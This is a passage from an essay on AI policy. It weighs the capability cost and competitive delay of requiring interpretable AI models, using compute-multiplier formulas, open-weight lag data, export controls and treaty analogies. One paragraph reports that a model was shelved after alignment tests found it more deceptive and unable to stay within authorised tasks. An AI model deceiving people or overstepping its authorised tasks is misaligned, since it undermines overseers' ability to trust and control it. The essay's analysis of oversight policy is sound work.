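*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, makes a similar argument about research, that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Neural networks lacked suitable hardware for decades, until researchers found that graphics chips built for video games were good at multiplying large tables of numbers. According to Hooker, a network that learned to recognise cats in 2012 used 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and a year later researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

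Some of the cost of readable models may come from running them on chips designed for opaque ones. The clearest example is OpenAI's sparse models, which current chips handle inefficiently. A state that paid for chips better suited to these models might reduce this cost, though nobody knows by how much. The advantage might not last, since general-purpose machines soon caught up with ICOT's special hardware. A concept module like Steerling's avoids the problem because it runs on the same chips as opaque models.

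### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computation win by a large margin in the long run. Researchers often build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes theirs. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

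The histories of Cyc and Eurotra fit Sutton's claim well, since people had to write both by hand. But the claim concerns the knowledge people put in, not whether they can read the result. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second. Search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends, along with learning, and every step of it is explicit. Programs that search for short rule lists or machine-checked proofs also improve with more computation.

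Models built on named concepts are a harder case, because the list of concepts is human knowledge. Sutton thought the contents of minds were too complex to describe so simply, so he would presumably expect the concepts to hold a model back more as it grows. Guide Labs' small models are weak evidence against this, because the penalty for adding the concept module did not grow with scale. However, those models could also use an unreadable residual.

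Based on Ho and colleagues' figures, even without more computation, better algorithms would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total increase. People were still supplying ideas, though many were about how to use computation well.

### A price war over explanations

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two firms that sell the same kind of AI-based product, such as loans. Each firm chooses its quality q and price p. A customer's benefit from a firm is

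θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

where θ is how much the customer cares about quality and |x − e| is how poorly the firm's style of explanation suits them. The level of explanation ξ runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and t is how much customers mind a poor fit. A government can set ξ and either require it or let firms choose whether to provide it.

Explanations cost the firms nothing in this model, yet a rule requiring full explanations can hurt everyone. Suppose one firm lists the factors behind a decision and the other describes what would have changed it. Some customers prefer the first style and some the second, so each firm can charge a little more without losing all its customers. If the firms offer equal quality, each charges t(1 − ξ). With a million customers, t = €100 and €1 million spent on quality by each firm (invented numbers), the outcome is:

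| Level of explanation | Price | Each firm's revenue | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €10 | €5 million | €4 million |
| 96% | €4 | €2 million | €1 million |
| 98% | €2 | €1 million | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −€1 million |

At 100% explanation, every customer understands both firms' decisions equally well and buys the cheaper product. The firms undercut each other until neither can recover what it spent on quality, so both leave the market and customers lose the product. Without regulation, the firms would stop at 96%, even though explaining the rest is free.

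In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, requiring explanations generally leaves society at least as well off as making them optional, provided the government chooses the level well. American and European law require some explanation but not a full one. Lenders have operated under the American rule for about fifty years without leaving the market, but their experience doesn't test the case in which the model predicts harm.

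The model is a poor guide to capability pressure. Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explanations are free and that they don't reduce accuracy, and they defend the second assumption with Rudin's evidence about structured data. That assumption might hold for a lender, but it doesn't hold for a laboratory that has to train a readable language model.

### From extra computation to delay

The compute multiplier becomes easier to judge as a delay. Suppose an opaque model reaches a certain capability today with C operations. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of g each year, an opaque model will need C/gᵀ operations after T years, and a readable model with a compute multiplier of k will need k times that. The readable model can match today's opaque model on today's budget when

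k × C/gᵀ = C, and therefore T = ln k / ln g.

Ho and colleagues estimated g by combining 179 models' scores on 38 benchmarks into a single scale and comparing the results with the computation used in training. Their central estimate is 6, but it is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50 depending on which family of Meta's Llama models they used to measure how much extra computation helps. When they included only the models with the most efficient algorithms of their time, the central estimate was 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

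| Compute multiplier k | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 6 | Delay if g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.8 years |

If g were 1, algorithms would not be improving and the readable model would never catch up on the same budget.

A model like Steerling, whose multiplier might be from 1 to 2, could be anywhere from zero to about five months behind. OpenAI's sparse models, with multipliers of 100 to 1,000, would be two and a half to four years behind at g = 6.

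These figures assume a fixed budget. If a state also quadrupled its training computation every year, it would progress by a factor of 24 a year instead of 6, and a multiplier of 100 would mean a delay of 1.4 years. The figures also assume that the readable side can use every improvement the opaque side discovers. If opaque methods improve by a factor of 6 a year and readable ones by only 4, the multiplier grows by half each year, and an initial multiplier of 2 becomes 15 after five years. This could happen if companies keep their methods secret or if some improvements work only in opaque networks.

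### Ceilings and faster progress

The formula fails if readable models have a ceiling on their performance, because the multiplier then depends on the target. Take the law for loss used earlier and add a floor, f, below which the readable model's loss can't fall:

- Opaque model: L = a × C^(−α)
- Readable model: L = f + a × C^(−α)

To reach the same loss L, the readable model needs k = (L / (L − f))^(1/α) times as much computation. With Madsen and colleagues' α of 0.06 and an invented floor of 0.1, the results are:

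| Target loss | Multiplier | Delay if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 years |
| 1.0 | 6 | 1.0 years |
| 0.5 | 41 | 2.1 years |
| 0.2 | about 100,000 | 6.4 years |
| 0.1 | infinite | never |

A researcher who measured only the first row would report a small, tolerable multiplier and be badly wrong about later models. The language models that worked entirely through 623 concepts probably have a high floor, and hand-written rules for recognising speech may have had one too. A model with an unreadable residual could have a floor of zero, but then there may be a ceiling on how much of the model people can read.

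Faster progress shortens the delay for any fixed multiplier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If the logarithm of yearly efficiency gains had also risen sevenfold, a multiplier of 100 would mean a delay of four or five months instead of 2.6 years. One company's scores on one collection of code are limited evidence for that assumption, and loss can also fall because of larger training runs or better data.

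A shorter delay may not make the preference easier to keep. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a hundredfold difference in computation corresponds to about 0.77 units of capability, more than the 0.56 units between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Faster progress lets the interpretable model make up that difference sooner, but opaque models advance just as fast, so the gap on any given day stays the same. Each month of lead may also matter more, because a rival can do more with it. If the companies with the best models use them to speed up their research, their algorithms may improve faster than everyone else's, which would increase the multiplier.

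### Delays and sacrifices that people accept

People already accept delays like the shorter ones in these tables when they use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Several earlier flagship models were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

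Other measurements give similar or longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates an average delay of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, since developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers.

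At g = 6, a delay of 93 days corresponds to a compute multiplier of 1.6, 177 days to 2.4, and ten months to 4.5. A readable model with a multiplier in that range would be about as far behind as models that many people choose today. By March 2025, Meta had counted more than a billion downloads of its Llama models and their variants, including repeat downloads.

But users of open-weight models get something in return for the delay. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases on a phone with no signal. A hospital might value an interpretable model just as directly. Much of the benefit of a safer frontier model,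 however, goes to people who didn't pay for it, so buyers are less likely to choose one on their own.

Companies sometimes delay a release for safety. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. Customers also dislike deceptive assistants, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back as well as a safety one.

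Moonshot gave up some capability rather than time. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model still led the open-weight field in December. Its predecessor had scored only 33% on the test, so Moonshot gave up part of an improvement in one skill, whereas a readability requirement could affect every skill.

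Neither company was trying to make its model readable, but the two cases show that competition hasn't driven safety to zero, even among companies only months apart.

### Spending a lead on interpretability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that well-enforced controls on chip exports to China could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years. They could then use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. If both sides reached those systems at the same time, he expected geopolitical pressure to make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

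Amodei wanted to use the lead for tools that inspect opaque models, which he compared to a medical scan. But a state could instead use it for models that are readable from the start. By the delay formula, a one-year lead covers a multiplier of 6 and a two-year lead covers 36. That would be enough for a model like Steerling, even if its multiplier were several times the current estimate, but not for OpenAI's sparse models.

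The lead seems shorter than he hoped. If the best Chinese open-weight model is three to ten months behind, the lead covers a multiplier between 1.6 and 4.5. This comparison could be wrong in either direction, because laboratories on both sides may have better unreleased models. It also can't show how small the lead would have been without the controls.

His own timetable was also tight. He thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Adding two years to the later arrival date gives 2029, which is still before 2030. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems sooner, by 2027, but in December 2026 its interpretability team still didn't trust its tools to do that.

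Several companies also share any national lead, and one that slows down alone may fall behind the others. If Anthropic had waited a year for better interpretability tools, OpenAI and Google could have gone ahead. Amodei acknowledged this in a footnote, where he doubted that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democracies.

Export controls may also make rivals more hostile, which counteracts the safety benefit of a larger lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.4. Suppose controls reduce the follower's capability to 0.5 but raise enmity to 0.75. The gap grows to 0.3, but the leader's safety level is still 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.3. Controls improve safety only if they widen the gap by a larger proportion than they increase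 enmity, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to know whether they do.

Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, and Amodei wrote that the company hoped to turn interpretability into a business advantage. These interests are a reason to check his estimates, but not to dismiss the argument. The argument is sound if the lead is long enough and the companies that share the lead can agree to use it.

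In 2025 Amodei opposed requiring companies to scan their models, because it wasn't clear what a law should specify. By 2026 he wanted governments to do more, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. None of the four tests requires anyone to be able to interpret the model, so an opaque model could pass them all. Amodei also wants tighter export controls and a coalition of democracies that share chips among themselves, deny them to others, and gradually admit any country that meets their standards.

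### What an agreement would change

If every competitor has to use readable models, using them no longer puts any one competitor at a disadvantage. All of them progress more slowly, but their order stays roughly the same. In the race between states with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, suppose both promise complete safety. Their scores fall to −0.2 and −0.4, so the same state wins, and the disaster doesn't happen. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected benefit rises from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. At full enmity, the follower regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster, so it gains nothing from the agreement and has no reason to sign.

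The follower also has a reason to cheat. If the leader keeps its promise, the follower can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which is worth almost 0.8 to it instead of 0.5. An agreement therefore needs a way for each side to check on the other.

Readability is hard to check. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors stood outside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk and measured what came out. No similar measurement shows whether a model is readable. Inspectors could examine the models a state showed them and still miss an opaque one in another data centre, or an approved model that did most of its computation through the residual. Counting chips and measuring each data centre's computing use might be easier, but this would limit the size of models without ensuring that they were readable.

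AI companies have started to discuss another kind of limit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve. Under such a rule a laboratory could keep its opaque models, but it would have to understand them better before making them more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that Amodei has also called for coordination on the pace of development, which is a large change from his position in 2025.

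Loss is easier to measure than readability, but it misses part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within the limit and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning. Somebody would also have to define the milestones for understanding, and a company that judged its own progress would be tempted to set them low.

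Publishing loss curves can also change the risk, depending on how hostile the companies are to each other. In the two-team example, making the teams' capabilities public reduces the risk from 56% to 42% at an enmity of 0.5, even without an agreement, but makes no difference at full enmity.

States have sometimes agreed to give up a useful technology together. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed outside, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Amodei's coalition has a similar mix of rewards and penalties. But chemical companies could make affordable substitutes, which probably helped as much as the trade rules. Under a treaty that required interpretable models, each member would have to wait a few months if those models had a multiplier of 2, but years if they had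 a multiplier of 100. In the second case, a member that secretly trained an opaque model could gain a lead of years over the members that complied.
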